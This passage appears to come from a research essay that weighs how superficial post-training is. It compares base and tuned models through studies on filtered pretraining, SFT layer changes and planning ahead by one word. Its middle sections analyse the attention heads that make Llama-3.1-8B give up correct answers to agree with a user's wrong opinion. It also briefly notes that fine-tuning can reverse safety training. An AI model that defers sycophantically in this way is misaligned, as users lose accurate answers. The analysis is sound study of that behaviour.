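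They then trained the filtered models on text about the subject to see how much of the knowledge would return. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens. When developers try to suppress such knowledge in post-training instead, a few hundred steps or fewer can usually restore it.

This contrast is good evidence for the claim about facts. Post-training that suppresses knowledge seems to leave most of it in the model, where a little more training can bring it back, whereas a model that never learned the subject needs far more training. The 300 million tokens are 400 times LIMA's tuning set, but less than 1% of the text that Vergara-Browne and colleagues count as SmolLM3's post-training. The experiment shows that later training is slow to teach a model a missing subject, but it doesn't test what a developer could achieve with a full post-training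 run.

The filtered models could still use information about the subject when the prompt supplied it. They lacked the facts, but they had learned from the remaining data the general ability to read and apply them. This supports treating claims about facts separately from claims about capabilities.

The experiment can't show whether the facts normally come from pretraining or mid-training, because every filtered model had the subject removed from both, although one version used a lighter filter on the annealing data. To separate the two stages, the researchers would need to filter the subject from only one of them. The annealing mix also contained extra "instructive" data, and the researchers skipped formal instruction tuning because their tests only required answers to single questions. The experiment therefore compares a mid-trained base with later tuning.

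### Attention heads before and after tuning

Attention heads are small units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that lead a model to give up a correct answer when a user states a wrong one.

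They ran the model on a multiple-choice question with and without the user's opinion. They then copied the output of one head from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the correct answer. An effect of 0 means no movement and 1 means full recovery. In the tuned model, a small group of heads in the first half of the network carried the opinion, and another group in the second half retrieved the answer. Replacing the output of just four of the early heads reduced the share of questions on which the model gave in from 100% to 13.5%. (The test included only questions on which it had given in.)

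To see whether post-training had created these heads, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the released Llama-3.1-8B base.

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Average effect, base → tuned | 0.051 → 0.116 | 0.117 → 0.118 |
| Correlation between base and tuned | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, tuned effect against base effect | 1.33 | 1.01 |

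Most of the mechanism was therefore present before post-training, which left answer retrieval almost unchanged but more than doubled the average effect of the strongest early heads. Part of that doubling may come from selection, since the average covers the ten heads that were strongest in the tuned model, and heads chosen that way tend to look weaker in the base model. The slope of 1.33 suggests a smaller increase. Still, the increase seems real, because the early effects vary about twice as much in the tuned model as in the base model (the slope divided by the correlation, 1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 2).

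It is less clear that the base model's behaviour was sycophancy. The base model has no chat template, and Chen and colleagues thought "I believe" would not reliably identify a user in plain text, so they replaced the opinion with the statement "The answer is (B)", followed by the same words for the model to complete. Repeating "B" is a sensible way to continue such a document, and Chan and colleagues' argument about plausible continuations applies here. For the comparison, the tuned model got the same wording but kept its chat template, which may account for some of the difference in strength.

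### Planning a word ahead

Post-training doesn't strengthen every mechanism. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether Qwen 3 models prepare for a word before they write it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", it should write "is" because "1" comes next.

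Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an". On the subtraction task, the tuned models were much better at choosing "is", and only they eventually did so reliably. The base models could subtract, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb. Tuning seems to have helped the larger models use that number one word earlier.

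Hanna and Ameisen attribute the split to training data, because the "a"/"an" examples resemble ordinary pretraining text while the dog problem involves maths, a focus of instruction tuning. That is plausible, but they compared the base and tuned models only by their answers, and traced the internal mechanism only in the tuned models. There they found features, or patterns of activity, that represented the upcoming word. Some smaller tuned models had these features but often chose the wrong article, and multiplying the features' activity by five greatly improved their choice of "an". If the same intervention made a base model write "is", it would suggest that tuning had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

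### Whether a stronger mechanism is a superficial change

A model gives the answer with the highest score, so changing the strength of an existing influence on the scores can reverse its answer. Suppose the correct answer leads a wrong one by 3 points before the user gives an opinion, and the opinion adds 2 points to the wrong one. The model still answers correctly. If tuning doubles the opinion's effect, the wrong answer wins by 1 point, even though the model knows the same facts as before.

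This could be a very small change under the information version of the hypothesis. Picking one of 1,024 heads takes 10 bits and storing a new strength for it takes another 16, so adjusting ten heads would take 260 bits. But nobody appears to have tested whether turning up those ten heads in the base model is enough to reproduce the tuned model's behaviour.

LIMA's wording is harder to apply, because a tendency to defer to the user is neither knowledge nor a format. A defender could call it a format by arguing that tuning only makes the model imitate deferential writers in web text more often, but then almost any behaviour that a base model occasionally shows would count as a format. The same difficulty arises when pass@k is applied to solutions. It seems better to say that post-training can change how a model uses its knowledge, and that this can matter as much to a user as a change in the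 knowledge itself.

A change that further tuning easily undoes isn't necessarily superficial. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that later fine-tuning could reverse a model's safety training, but that the model then relearned the safe behaviour faster than it had first learned it. Some effect of the original training had evidently remained after the behaviour had gone.

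### Large changes and important ones

Post-training might seem superficial if it affected only the last few layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared released base models with their SFT versions for Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the similarity of internal activity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 (1 means identical in structure) until roughly the last eighth of the layers, then fell to about 0.94.

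But the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones that most affect performance. Zhao and colleagues also tuned OLMo 2 models on school maths (GSM8K) with small adapters, placing them in only some layers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with adapters in one fifth of its layers, between the input and the middle, and 28% with adapters in every layer. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% with adapters in only the top fifth, compared with 19% for all layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) similarly found that weights changed most in the upper layers, while changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with better performance. This also supports the objection to treating only output-layer changes as superficial.

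The maths scores for Zhao's adapters are oddly low. The mid-trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model in *ReMiT* scored 48.1% from a prompt alone. If Zhao's model is comparable, the adapters elicited less than half of what a prompt could. The best place for an adapter may therefore depend on how easily it can elicit a skill the model already has, and may not be where the model would learn a new one.

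In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in a base model with the same blocks from its SFT version. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this changed accuracy on the MMLU exam by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. They report that replacing middle layers helped and replacing the first or last layers hurt, but differences that small could easily be chance. The swaps suggest that SFT left most of the knowledge tested by MMLU unchanged.

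The measure of weight change includes only the attention weights, so it could miss new facts almost entirely if Kaplan's results hold for these models too.

### What a released base can't show about origins

None of these comparisons included a base model without mid-training, so they can't show whether the mechanisms that base and tuned models share came from raw text or from mid-training.

This matters most for the late heads in Llama, which barely changed in post-training. In the experiment, these heads connected an answer with its letter. Models seem to learn this multiple-choice format rather late, and instruction data probably helps, so much of the heads' development could have happened in mid-training. Mid-training might also have shaped the early heads, since a dataset of polite replies to requests could teach a model to give weight to what the other person has just said. Either mechanism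 could also have come from ordinary web pages, which include many quizzes and many examples of people agreeing with each other.

No published study appears to have followed one of these mechanisms through the raw, mid-trained and tuned checkpoints of a single model. The closest is Liu and colleagues' comparison of layer activity before and after fine-tuning on code. Zhao's team compared only the released OLMo 2 bases with the SFT versions, although the Allen Institute publishes earlier checkpoints that they could have included.

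Even a complete series of checkpoints would only show when a mechanism appeared. To find out whether instruction data strengthens the opinion heads, researchers would have to run the head analysis on a pair of models like Bilibili's.
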